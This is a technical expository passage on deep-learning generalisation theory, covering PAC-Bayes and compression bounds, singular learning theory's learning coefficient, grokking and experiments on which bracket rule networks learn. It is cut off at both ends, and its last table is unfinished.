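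Pakman and colleagues also doubt that volume is a basic explanation. The same weights could generalise well to one test set and badly to another. The researchers think the volume hypothesis follows from the preference for simple functions, which comes from the network and the distribution of its random weights. If so, good solutions should fill most of the space only when the target is simple in the way the network favours.

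### What the optimiser adds

Choices that leave the prior unchanged can still affect the result of training. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, and cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues measured these average errors on the odd-or-even digit task:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | standard | 1.13% |
| 128 | standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | four times standard | 2.14% |

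With a larger learning rate, which sets the size of each step, batches of 512 gave nearly the same probabilities for the most common functions as batches of 128 at the standard rate. The effect of batch size also depends on the loss, since larger batches generalised better with squared error. Among the variants of SGD, Adam and Adagrad found similar functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

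Mingard and colleagues call the optimiser's effects second-order, because they are small compared with probabilities that vary over tens or hundreds of orders of magnitude. But they are large enough to matter for predicting which concept a network will learn. If one function has three times the posterior probability of another, and the optimiser shifts the ratio by a factor of ten towards the less probable one, training will find that function more often. The posterior can therefore rule out nearly all the functions that fit the data but leave uncertain which of the remaining few training will find most often.

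The neural tangent kernel, a theoretical approximation of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps, gives further evidence that the details of training matter. On the digit task, the functions obtained with it accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability, compared with 97.7% for those obtained by Bayesian sampling. The researchers suggest that the infinitely small steps may explain the difference, but they had not established this.

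Unlike a random draw, training happens in an order, and Pakman and colleagues cite evidence that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. If training stops at the first perfect fit, this order could favour simple functions even if the prior did not. Finding that networks learn simple functions therefore cannot distinguish between the effect of the prior and the effect of learning order. On the digit task, the match with P_B persisted when Adagrad continued for 64 epochs (passes through the data) after reaching zero error, so the match does not depend on stopping early. But the order of learning could still have affected which function the network reached.

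The Gaussian process leaves out feature learning, in which a network's hidden layers come to respond to patterns useful for the task. In the infinite-width limit it describes, the hidden features stay as they were at the start, and training only changes how the network combines them. The comparisons in the 2020 study are therefore between SGD on finite-width networks and Bayesian sampling at infinite width. If the two probabilities disagree, the cause could be either the use of SGD or the difference in width.

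A third referee in the *Peer Review File* questioned how much the Boolean study added to existing theory on infinitely wide networks. These networks are equivalent to kernel methods, which make predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and the referee considered their ability to generalise relatively well understood. The authors replied that this theory can be used to calculate the error for a given task but does not explain why a network suits the task. They argued that explaining this also requires considering the functions that the network could have learned but did not. The referee accepted the revised paper.

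The authors agree that the infinite-width limit leaves out feature learning, which they believe accounts for most of the improvements engineers get from better architectures and training. In work they described to the referees, many networks trained to distinguish C classes ended up using only about C features in their final layer, even when the layer was wide enough for many more. Networks with fixed features typically generalised somewhat worse, but still reasonably well, so the authors treat feature learning as another second-order effect. That judgment is about the size of the error, and a posterior calculated from fixed features could still miss a change in the concept learned.

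## Bounds on error from the probability of the training data

The prior can be used to bound a network's likely error even when nobody can predict which function the network will learn. This requires only one number from the prior, the marginal likelihood P(S), which is the total prior probability of all functions that fit the training set S.

### Why flexible models score lower

Suppose the training set has 64 different inputs with yes-or-no labels. There are 2^64 ways to label them, and a model's probabilities for these labellings must add up to 1. A rigid model that can only label every input "yes" or every input "no" might give each of those two labellings a probability of 1/2. A flexible model that assigns equal probability to all labellings gives each of them 2^−64. If every label turns out to be "yes", both models can fit the data, but P(S) is 2^63 times higher for the rigid one. A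 flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so less is left for the one that occurs.

The physicist David MacKay called the resulting penalty the Occam factor. For a model with one adjustable weight:

P(S) ≈ (likelihood at the best weight) × (width of the range of weights that fit) / (width of the range the prior allows)

The Occam factor is the width of the range of weights that fit the data, divided by the width of the range the prior allows. If the prior allows any value in a range 10 units wide and only a stretch of 0.1 fits the data, the factor is 1/100, a penalty of about 6.6 bits. This penalty follows automatically from averaging over the prior. When the labels have no errors and the best weight fits them all, the likelihood at that weight is 1, so P(S) equals the Occam factor.

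### From a probability to a guarantee

A PAC-Bayes bound turns P(S) into a limit on error. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove one for a learner that fits every training label and picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probabilities. They assume that the m training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new data, and that some function labels that source perfectly. The learner's error ε on new data then satisfies:

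−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1)

The guarantee can fail because the training set is unusual, with probability at most δ, or because the learner happens to pick an unusually bad function, with probability at most γ. The user chooses δ and γ in advance.

The bound works because functions with high error rarely fit many examples. A function with an error of at least 3% has at most a 0.97^1000 chance, about 6 × 10^−14, of fitting 1,000 independent examples. The total prior probability of the functions that have this much error and still fit is therefore at most 6 × 10^−14 on average over possible training sets. For all but 1% of training sets, the total is at most a hundred times that. If P(S) is 2^−20, or about one in a million, these functions make up less than a hundred-thousandth of the posterior. The ln m and the m − 1 in the formula allow for not knowing P(S),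 and therefore which error threshold to use, before seeing the labels.

With 64 labels and a uniform prior over functions, P(S) is 2^−64. If we leave out ln m and the two confidence terms, the limit on the error is 50.5%, which is no better than random guessing. (Dividing by m instead of m − 1 would give exactly 50%.) With 1,000 labels and P(S) = 2^−20, the limit is 1.4%. Including the omitted terms, with δ and γ both at 1%, raises these limits to 60% and 3.0%.

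P(S) is at least as large as the prior probability of any single function that fits. If a 12-bit rule matches every label, P(S) is therefore at least 2^−12 under the 2^(−K) prior, however many labels there are. Without the extra terms, the limit on the error is at most 12.4% after 64 examples and 0.8% after 1,000. This limit applies to the learner's whole posterior, including when it picks a different rule.

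Mingard and colleagues use a similar bound to explain why the unbiased learner's error in the seven-feature experiments rose in a straight line as they raised the cap on complexity. About 2^K functions have a complexity of at most K bits, so with 100 labels, raising the cap by one bit adds up to 0.7 percentage points to the bound on the error.

### How closely the bound follows real errors

P(S) also measures how fast a model learns. It equals the probability of getting the first label right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. When the errors are small, ln(1/P(S)), which statisticians also call the free energy, is close to the expected number of mistakes if the model predicts the labels one at a time. Dividing by m gives the model's average error over the learning curve.

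The error at the end of the curve is usually lower than this average. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the error falls in proportion to m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the bound eventually stays within a constant multiple of the true error. Under a further condition on how much the errors vary, that multiple is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, each reduced to two classes. They estimated P(S) with a Gaussian process and compared the bound with the errors of trained networks. The bound rose as they randomised more of the labels, and with enough data it usually ranked the datasets correctly. As the training set grew, the bound fell at roughly the same rate as the true error. For 1,000 images of handwritten Japanese characters, it correctly ranked average pooling best, followed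 by max-pooling and then no pooling. They made these predictions from untrained networks and the training labels, without using test labels.

The bound did not capture the effects of network width or choice of optimiser. Valle-Pérez and Louis could not identify the cause of the remaining mismatches because the differences in error among modern architectures were too small.

The theorem applies to random draws from the posterior, but engineers train with SGD. If SGD never makes a function more than ten times as probable as the posterior does, dividing γ by ten restores the guarantee. With 1,000 examples, this raises the error bound by only about 0.2 percentage points. Larger differences between SGD and the posterior, such as the one in the earlier experiment with partly random digit labels, could invalidate the guarantee.

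### Guarantees for randomised and compressed networks

A more general PAC-Bayes bound covers any learner that draws its weights from a distribution Q, even one that makes some training errors. The bound replaces ln(1/P(S)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures the information needed to get from the prior P to Q. The two quantities are equal if Q is the posterior of a learner that fits every label.

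In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy used this version to calculate bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. Earlier bounds for such networks were vacuous, meaning that they allowed an error of 100%. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks, 15 years after Langford and Caruana applied the method to shallow ones.

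Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then added random noise to each weight and used gradient descent on the weights and the amount of noise to minimize the bound. More noise makes Q broader, which can bring it closer to the prior, but it also causes more training errors. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so the divergence mostly reflects how training changed the weights.

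| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error with noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | vacuous |

A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the smallest network needed about 7,400 bits of information, or one bit for every 63 weights. The same network needed about 39 times as much to fit random labels. The bounds are about five to six times the measured errors, so they show that the networks generalise but not how well.

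Valle-Pérez and Louis give one reason such bounds are loose. Many weight settings compute the same function, so a divergence between distributions over weights can include differences that don't affect the function. They prove that the divergence between the corresponding distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence over weights. Dziugaite and Roy also suspected that grouping equivalent networks together would lower their bounds.

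Compression bounds use a code for the network instead of noise. If a compressed network takes L bits, we can give it a prior probability of 2^(−L). Ignoring the confidence terms, a 5,000-bit code for a network that fits all 55,000 labels limits the error to about 6%. At 32 bits per weight, the smallest network in the table would take about 15 million bits, making the bound useless. In 2018, Arora and co-authors showed that networks can be compressed if small changes to the weights do not grow too much from layer to layer, but their bound was still vacuous. Zhou and co-authors obtained non-vacuous but very loose bounds for compressed networks trained on large datasets.

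These guarantees apply to the noisy or compressed network, which may behave differently from the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to bound the error of the trained network itself.

Researchers published bounds for language models in 2024 and 2025. Language models don't meet the usual assumptions, because neighbouring words depend on each other and the usual loss has no upper limit. A bound therefore has to either treat larger units, such as documents, as the independent examples or use a theorem for dependent data. It also has to limit the loss. For a compression bound, the compressed description must include everything that training changed in the model, including memorised facts.

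### Bayes complexity and depth

For functions with continuous outputs, an exact match between a random network and a given function usually has a probability of zero. Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Bayes Complexity of Learners vs Overfitting*, therefore allow a tolerance. They define the sharp complexity of a function g as:

χ(g, ε²) = −log P(the network's mean squared difference from g is at most ε²)

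Głuch and Urbanke define a function's complexity χ as the negative log of the prior probability that a network with random weights matches the function to within a tolerance ε. They prove a PAC-Bayes bound in which the main part of the excess error grows with the square root of χ/n, where n is the number of examples. They also define a limiting complexity, which measures how fast χ grows as ε shrinks. If the limiting complexity is 3, reducing ε to a tenth makes the prior probability about 1,000 times smaller.

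For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, a piecewise linear function with c bends has a limiting complexity between (2c + 1)/5 and 2c + 1. The upper bound is the number of quantities the weights must fix: the position and size of each bend, and one overall offset. Spare units don't add to this number because their bends can lie outside the relevant input range.

A linear model multiplies fixed functions, such as polynomials, by adjustable coefficients and adds the results. With 100 coefficients, every function it can compute has a limiting complexity of 100, except the function that is always zero. Even a constant function requires all 100 coefficients to take particular values. In the network, a constant function has a limiting complexity of at most 1, so the network's prior favours simple functions in a way that the linear model's does not.

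Depth can also make a function simpler. Suppose a function repeats a pattern of 100 bends 100 times. A network with two layers of weights has to produce all 10,000 bends separately, and the function's limiting complexity grows in proportion to that number. A network with four layers can build the pattern once, make shifted copies and add them up. The number of quantities it has to fix is proportional to the bends in one pattern plus the number of repeats, here 200. This is only an upper limit, since a construction that fixes fewer quantities may exist, but it is enough to show that the function is simpler for the four-layer network.

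Głuch and Urbanke conclude that the deeper network needs far fewer samples for the same bound on error. They compare only bounds, so this doesn't prove that the shallower network would make more errors. The more useful result for predicting which concepts a network learns is that repetition can make a function simple for one architecture and complex for another.

### When complexity scores rank models wrongly

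Lotfi and colleagues objected in 2022 that the marginal likelihood can rank models wrongly. P(S) measures how well the prior predicts the training data, but the error on new data depends on the posterior. The table illustrates the difference with an invented example. Its middle columns give the probability each model assigns to the correct next label as it learns 1,000 labels.

| Model | First 100 labels | Next 900 labels | ln(1/P(S)) | Error on the next label |
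|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 98% | 20.2 | 2% |
| B | 50% | 99.9% | 70.2 | 0.1% |

P(S) is more than 10^21 times higher for model A, but model B now makes a twentieth as many errors. Without the confidence terms, the error bounds are 2.0% for model A and 6.8% for model B. Both bounds hold, but they rank the models in the wrong order because model B's slow start still lowers its P(S).

One remedy is to score only the later labels, given the earlier ones. On the last 900 labels, model B scores better, with 0.9 against 18.2. The power-law result of Valle-Pérez and Louis partly justifies using the full score. If the errors of two models fall at the same rate, their bounds exceed the true errors by about the same factor, so the ranking is correct. In Valle-Pérez and Louis's experiments, the rate depended mostly on the dataset, which helps explain why the bound was useful for comparing architectures.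 The ranking is less reliable when one model starts worse but improves faster.

Many other complexity measures have done worse. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a 2019 study by Jiang and co-authors that compared over 40 measures while varying training settings such as the learning rate. Measures based on weight norms and margins often moved in the opposite direction from the error. The best one measured sharpness, which is how much the loss rises under the most harmful small change to the weights, but no theorem explained its success. In a 2020 follow-up, Dziugaite and co-authors found that a measure can do well on average and still fail badly in some cases. When they varied depth and width, every PAC-Bayes and sharpness measure failed in a significant number of experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that some norm-based bounds increase with more training data while the real error falls.

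These studies mostly tested measures computed from the trained weights, so they do not directly refute a bound based on P(S). But many of them varied the optimiser's settings, which P(S) cannot account for. The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible, since P(S) is a useful guide to the effects of data and architecture but a poor guide to the effects of training details.

In *Neural Complexity Measures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to predict the gap between a model's training loss and its true loss, instead of designing a measure by hand. The second network learned from examples of the gap on related tasks. On sine curves, its predictions explained 96% of the variance in the gap. This shows that the gap can be predicted, but because the network learned from observed gaps, its success doesn't support any particular definition of simplicity.

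### What the prior contributes

PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any prior that the user fixes before seeing the data, and they are low when the prior suits the data, whether or not it favours simple functions. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to one lookup table filled in by coin tosses. If 1,000 training labels match that table, the bound on the error is below 0.1% without the confidence terms, even though the function has no short description in any ordinary language.

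In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this dependence on the prior to criticise explanations of deep learning that appeal to simplicity. In classical theory, a learner's training error is provably a good guide to its true error if its whole set of functions has low capacity. Sterkenburg et al. know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. Compression bounds, an apparent candidate, are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short codes under the chosen prior. Calling those functions simple does not explain why functions with short codes fit the data.

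Their criticism is correct about what the bounds can justify. It applies less to a bound that uses a network's measured prior, because that prior is a fact about the network and not a recommendation. A high P(S) for photographs then explains why this network can learn them from few examples, but not why photographs suit the network's prior.

### Two concepts with the same guarantee

Neither a network's error rate nor a bound on it determines which concept the network has learned. If the source never produces a string on which the equal-count and nested bracket rules disagree, P(S) includes the prior probabilities of both rules, so the bound is the same whichever rule the posterior favours.

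The bound does little to distinguish two rules that disagree only on rare strings. If they disagree on one string in 10,000, a network that has learned the wrong rule has an error of only 0.01%, far below the 1.4% limit in the earlier example. With P(S) still at 2^−20, the bound would not reach 0.01% until there were about 139,000 examples, or roughly 360,000 with the confidence terms included. A network that relies on a shortcut can therefore have a small and valid bound, but the guarantee no longer applies if the source later changes and the strings that separate the rules become common.

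## The learning coefficient: complexity measured in weight space

To predict which of the two bracket rules a Bayesian learner would favour, we have to split the marginal likelihood P(S) between the networks that compute one rule and those that compute the other. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, gives an approximate formula for this split when the training set is large. The formula balances how well each solution fits against how much room there is around it in weight space, which is measured by the learning coefficient, λ.

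### How fast the volume shrinks

Classical statistics penalises a model for every parameter. This works for a regular model, where different parameter values always give different predictions and any small change to the best values makes the fit measurably worse. Neural networks are singular, which means these conditions fail. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output, but a parameter count still includes them.

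λ replaces the parameter count. The loss here is the average of −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, using natural logarithms. The excess loss of a weight setting is its expected loss minus the lowest loss the network can reach. Let V(ε) be the share of the prior on weight settings with an excess loss of at most ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, under Watanabe's conditions:

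V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that has a much weaker effect than λ. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more weight settings are nearly optimal. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of extra bits of information about the weights needed to halve the excess loss.

Take a single weight w between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is w², it is at most ε when w lies within √ε of zero. This interval has a width of 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

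| Tolerated excess loss ε | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. In a singular model it can be much lower. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an excess loss of a²b², which arises when a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is always zero. The best settings form two crossing lines, because if either weight is zero, the other no longer matters. The area where the excess loss is below ε is of order √ε × log(1/ε), so λ is 1/2 instead of the regular value of 1, and m is 2.

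Głuch and Urbanke's limiting complexity is the same kind of exponent, and with squared error it equals 2λ.

λ and P(f) describe different features of the same weight space. P(f) is the volume of the region that computes f exactly. With continuous outputs or probabilities that volume is usually zero, and λ measures how fast the region of near matches shrinks towards it.

### What the free energy predicts

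The free energy F is −log of the marginal likelihood, or ln(1/P(S)) when the labels have no errors. Watanabe proved that for n examples:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss of the best weights on those examples. The full formula also subtracts (m−1) log log n and has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The λ log n term follows from the definition of V(ε). Relative to the best weight setting, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by roughly e^(−n × excess loss). This factor is close to 1 when the excess loss is far below 1/n and close to 0 when it is far above. The volume that remains is therefore about V(1/n), or n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

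The formula also applies to the neighbourhood of each solution separately. For two solutions A and B:

log(odds of A against B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with lower λ, and does so more strongly as the number of examples grows. If their λ values differ by 1, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 examples.

Now suppose B has a loss 0.01 lower per example, but its λ is higher by 10. After 1,000 examples, B gains 10 from its better fit and loses 69 from its complexity, so A is far more probable. The two effects balance at about 9,100 examples. At 20,000, B gains 200 and loses 99, so more data from the same source has switched the posterior to the more accurate and more complex solution.

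The expected loss of the Bayesian average on new data exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n, where λ is the same coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the excess is 0.005.

The remainder stays bounded but can still matter in practice. If it favoured A by 100 in the example above, the switch would come at about 19,900 examples instead of 9,100. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that at realistic amounts of data, the theory's errors can be very large for networks with many weights, possibly exponential in the number of weights.

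### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent for the neighbourhood of one trained solution, w*. They start a random walk at w* and combine gradient steps on small batches with random noise, while a penalty pulls the walk back towards w*. The estimate is:

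λ ≈ nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

β controls how strongly the walk is biased toward low loss, and Watanabe's theory suggests setting it to 1/log n. With an excess loss of w², a long walk visits each w with probability proportional to e^(−nβw²), and the average of nβw² is exactly 1/2, which is the correct λ. With an excess loss of w⁴, the average of nβw⁴ is 1/4, which is also the correct λ.

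In real networks, the estimate also depends on β, the step size, the length of the walk and the strength of the pull, so comparing networks measured with the same settings is safer than relying on the absolute values. If w* is not a true minimum, the walk can find weights with lower loss, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative.

The estimate also describes the loss only at the scale that the walk explores. Suppose the excess loss is 0.0001w² + w⁴. The true λ is 1/2 because the squared term dominates very close to zero, where the excess loss is below about 10^−8. The squared term would barely affect a walk with nβ = 1,000, which would give an estimate of about 1/4. This number isn't the λ in the theorem, but it may be more useful than the true exponent for predicting what a network does with a limited amount of data.

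Levine says that λ has so far been used to track learning only in relatively small networks, and that the validation is preliminary. Researchers have used related estimators to identify tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-parameter language model.

### Grokking as a move between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time and then suddenly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) explains this as a move between two basins, regions of near-zero training loss. On this account, the network first enters a high-λ basin, where it memorises the answers, and later moves to one with lower λ, where it generalises.

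They trained networks to add numbers modulo 53, so that sums wrap around at 53, and repeated the training from 100 random starts. Each network had 1,024 hidden units that square their input. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on held-out sums climbed sharply. The estimate used only training data, but it revealed a change that training accuracy did not.

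Cullen and colleagues also measured the total curvature of the loss. Curvature and λ rose and fell together until the end of the transition. Curvature then rose again while λ kept falling until it reached a plateau, so a fall in curvature can't fully explain the fall in λ.

The formulas in the same paper do not predict this fall. They put λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for a memorising network whose hidden units are still random, and at about 80,900 for a generic generalising solution. The second figure is nearly half the total number of weights, 162,816, because it is calculated as if all 1,024 units were distinct, leaving out only one redundant scale per unit. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because those for memorisation treat the hidden weights as frozen and count only the output weights.

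A generalising solution with at most 343 distinct units would have a λ below the memorising maximum. Cullen and colleagues accept that a trained network might use fewer distinct units than it has. But they found that the final λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, and take this as evidence that wide networks are not just narrow ones with spare units. The measured fall in λ is therefore the main evidence for their account. It shows that λ and generalisation change together, but it doesn't show that a lower λ causes the change in generalisation.

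Watanabe's formula describes how the posterior changes as n grows, but in grokking n stays fixed while training continues. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They use λ to rank the basins and attribute the timing of the move between them to the training dynamics.

It is also unclear whether a low λ implies a particular mechanism. Researchers reverse-engineered networks trained on modular addition and found that these networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. Levine asks whether every exact solution with the lowest λ must work this way, with each active unit using a single frequency. Nobody has settled this even for addition modulo 5 with nine hidden units.

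### Using λ to choose between equal-loss rules

Wang and Murfet tried to change which of two concepts a network learns by changing λ. They used the bracket task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which the nested rule and the equal-count rule both give the same answer for every training string. For each training string, they estimated how giving it more weight would change λ in networks that had learned either rule.

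Two kinds of string affected the rules differently. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one kind and, for much of their length, more closing than opening brackets. Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no direct evidence about which rule is correct.

The researchers predicted that extra almost-nested strings would raise λ for the nested rule and make it less common among trained networks, and that extra almost-equal strings would do the same to the equal-count rule. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data. Scores on the separating strings run from 0 (equal-count rule) to 1 (nested rule).

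| Training data | Effect on λ | Mean score on separating strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested strings | Rose for the nested rule, barely changed for the equal-count rule | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal strings | Fell for both rules, most for the nested rule | 0.497 |

The almost-nested result is strong because both the change in λ and the change in behaviour matched the prediction, and all 100 networks learned the equal-count rule. The almost-equal strings also shifted behaviour in the predicted direction, but they did so by making the nested rule simpler instead of making the equal-count rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes small changes to the data, may not work well for changes this large.

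The mixture of outcomes on the original data is harder to explain. With the 200,000 training strings of the original bracket experiments, a difference of 1 in λ would give odds of 200,000 to 1. A two-to-one split would require a difference of only about 0.06. The terms the formula omits could offset a larger difference, but the split could also mean that SGD does not follow the posterior here. Changing the training data also changes every gradient step, so λ may not be the only reason the networks' behaviour changed.

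Wang and Murfet applied a related method to a language model with 3 million weights. They varied how much the model's training counted words that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The attention heads that copy repeated patterns hardly formed when these words were not counted, and formed sooner when they were counted four times as much as usual. This is weaker evidence for the theory, since removing the reward for copying would discourage it under almost any theory of learning.

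### λ and program length

The term λ log n resembles a description length because it is roughly the code length needed to specify the weights precisely enough for n examples. In 2025, Urdshals and co-authors constructed a two-part code whose excess length is λ log n to leading order. Unlike the length of a program, which is fixed, the code length for the weights grows with the amount of data, and λ measures how quickly it grows.

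Daniel Murfet has argued that λ, unlike program length, is also lower for programs that resist errors. A universal computer can be set up to read a program from a tape with a small probability of misreading each symbol. These error probabilities are adjustable, like the weights of a network, and the exact program is the point where they are all zero. If a single misreading of a symbol changes the output, that symbol can contribute up to 1/2 to λ, as in the w² example. If the program still gives the right answer after any s misreadings of the symbol, the loss is flatter around the exact program, and the contribution is at most 1/(s + 2).

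Two programs of the same length that fit equally well can therefore have different values of λ, and a longer program can have a lower λ than a shorter one. If the contributions of the symbols added up, a program with 100 fragile symbols at 1/2 each would have λ = 50, while one with 120 symbols that each survive one misreading would have λ of at most 40. Murfet describes the calculation as preliminary, and nobody knows whether training neural networks favours this kind of error correction.

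Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two measures more formally. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string the total probability of all the random programs that produce it. They construct a single program that uses random bits to choose a model's weights with increasing precision and to generate data from them. The probability that it produces a given dataset matches the marginal likelihood to within a factor of e^(π²/6), or about 5.2, however large the dataset. Since this program is one of those that contribute to M:

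−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded remainder

The remainder includes the length of the model's description, such as its architecture and prior, and the λ log n term covers the weights. The theorem relates the two kinds of complexity only through an upper bound, and other programs may be much shorter. For example, if a finite program can specify the best weights exactly, its length is fixed, so λ log n eventually exceeds it as n grows. The theorem also requires every possible outcome to keep some minimum probability, so it does not cover models with error-free labels.

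### Does λ say which functions a network favours?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that λ cannot explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over weights and on which function each weight setting computes. Watanabe's theorem holds for a very wide range of priors and models, so it does not by itself imply that functions with low λ are simple in any ordinary sense. Skalse instead attributes generalisation to P(f) favouring simple functions and to the similarity between SGD and Bayesian sampling.

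Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree 4 or less. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, the coefficient of x² is a product of three, and so on. The functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit the data point (1, 1). He says that the constant function is intuitively the simplest but that x⁴ has the lowest λ.

The example doesn't work as he describes it. To match any of these functions closely, the model has to get five coefficients right. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its target is zero, so λ is 5/2 for every function. The multiplicity m breaks the tie in favour of the constant, because m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴.

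His general point is still correct, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the model computes (1 − w²)x². Near w = 0 it computes almost exactly x², and the squared error grows as w⁴, so λ = 1/4. At w = 1 and w = −1 it computes the zero function, and the squared error grows with the square of the distance from either point, so λ = 1/2. A wider range of weights therefore closely approximates x² than zero, although most people would call zero simpler.

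In a reply under Skalse's post, Murfet accepted that such models exist, but answered that λ measures how complex a function's representation is in a particular model, not how complex the function itself is. In his view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but not why neural networks do so on real data. It largely reduces the second question to why λ is low for such networks and data. They agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about how much this reduction achieves. Skalse also thought that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but said that this needs a separate argument.

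Foré replied in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that Skalse's alternative also studies learning in singular models, so it could count as part of singular learning theory. Future work could then examine how P(f) and λ are related.

The criticism limits the use of λ for predicting which concept a network will learn. An estimate of λ reflects the actual architecture and data, so it can help compare two solutions once someone has found networks that implement them. Wang and Murfet had such networks for both bracket rules. Without such networks, researchers cannot tell from the theory which of the many functions that fit the data will have the lowest λ.

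### From the posterior to gradient descent

No theorem shows that gradient descent reaches solutions in the proportions that Watanabe's formula gives. Comparisons of SGD with Bayesian sampling show close agreement on some tasks and clear differences on others. Levine points out that Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule, but their derivation does not show that training favours solutions with low λ.

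One difference is that training has a starting point and a path, while the posterior depends only on the model, the prior and the data. Levine suggests studying the gap in deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. For suitable starting weights and inputs, Saxe and co-authors showed that a network with two such matrices learns each pattern linking inputs to outputs independently. If the true strength of a pattern is s, the learned strength a changes over time as:

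τ × da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The constant τ sets the time scale. Suppose one pattern has a strength of 2 and another has a strength of 1, and the network starts with a = 0.001 for both. It reaches half strength on the stronger pattern after about 1.9τ and on the weaker one after about 3.5τ. If it instead starts with a = 0.1 for the weaker pattern, it reaches half strength on that one after only 1.1τ, before the stronger one. The starting weights can therefore reverse the order in which the network learns the patterns, and they determine what it has learned if training stops early.

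The network stays near a saddle for a while before it learns each new pattern. At a saddle, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, so it does not apply there. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement as an open problem, along with proving or disproving that the replacement rises each time the loss drops.

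## How more data changes the feature a network relies on

According to Watanabe's formula, more data can move the posterior from a simple solution to a more accurate one. The two-part code predicts the same kind of switch, with easier arithmetic and no need to estimate λ. It also predicts that the concept a network learns depends on how many examples it gets, even if they all come from the same source.

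### When a longer rule pays for itself

A rule's description length is counted once in the total number of bits, while its prediction errors add to that total with every example. Let L be the length of the rule in bits, and let d be the extra bits it needs per example compared with the best possible predictions. After N examples, the expected total is L + N × d, plus an amount that is the same for every rule. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this sum to predict which input features a network will rely on.

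Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while an accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes nothing. After 1,000 examples, the shortcut's total is 400 bits, so it is still far ahead. The totals are equal when 100 + 0.3N = 1,000, which gives N = 3,000. After that, the accurate rule is cheaper. For any two rules, the crossover comes at:

N = (L of the complex rule − L of the simple rule) / (d of the simple rule − d of the complex rule)

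The waste depends on how often the shortcut fails. The table uses the same two lengths, assuming yes-or-no labels and a shortcut that gives accurate probabilities.

| Accuracy of the shortcut | Bits wasted per example | Examples before the accurate rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
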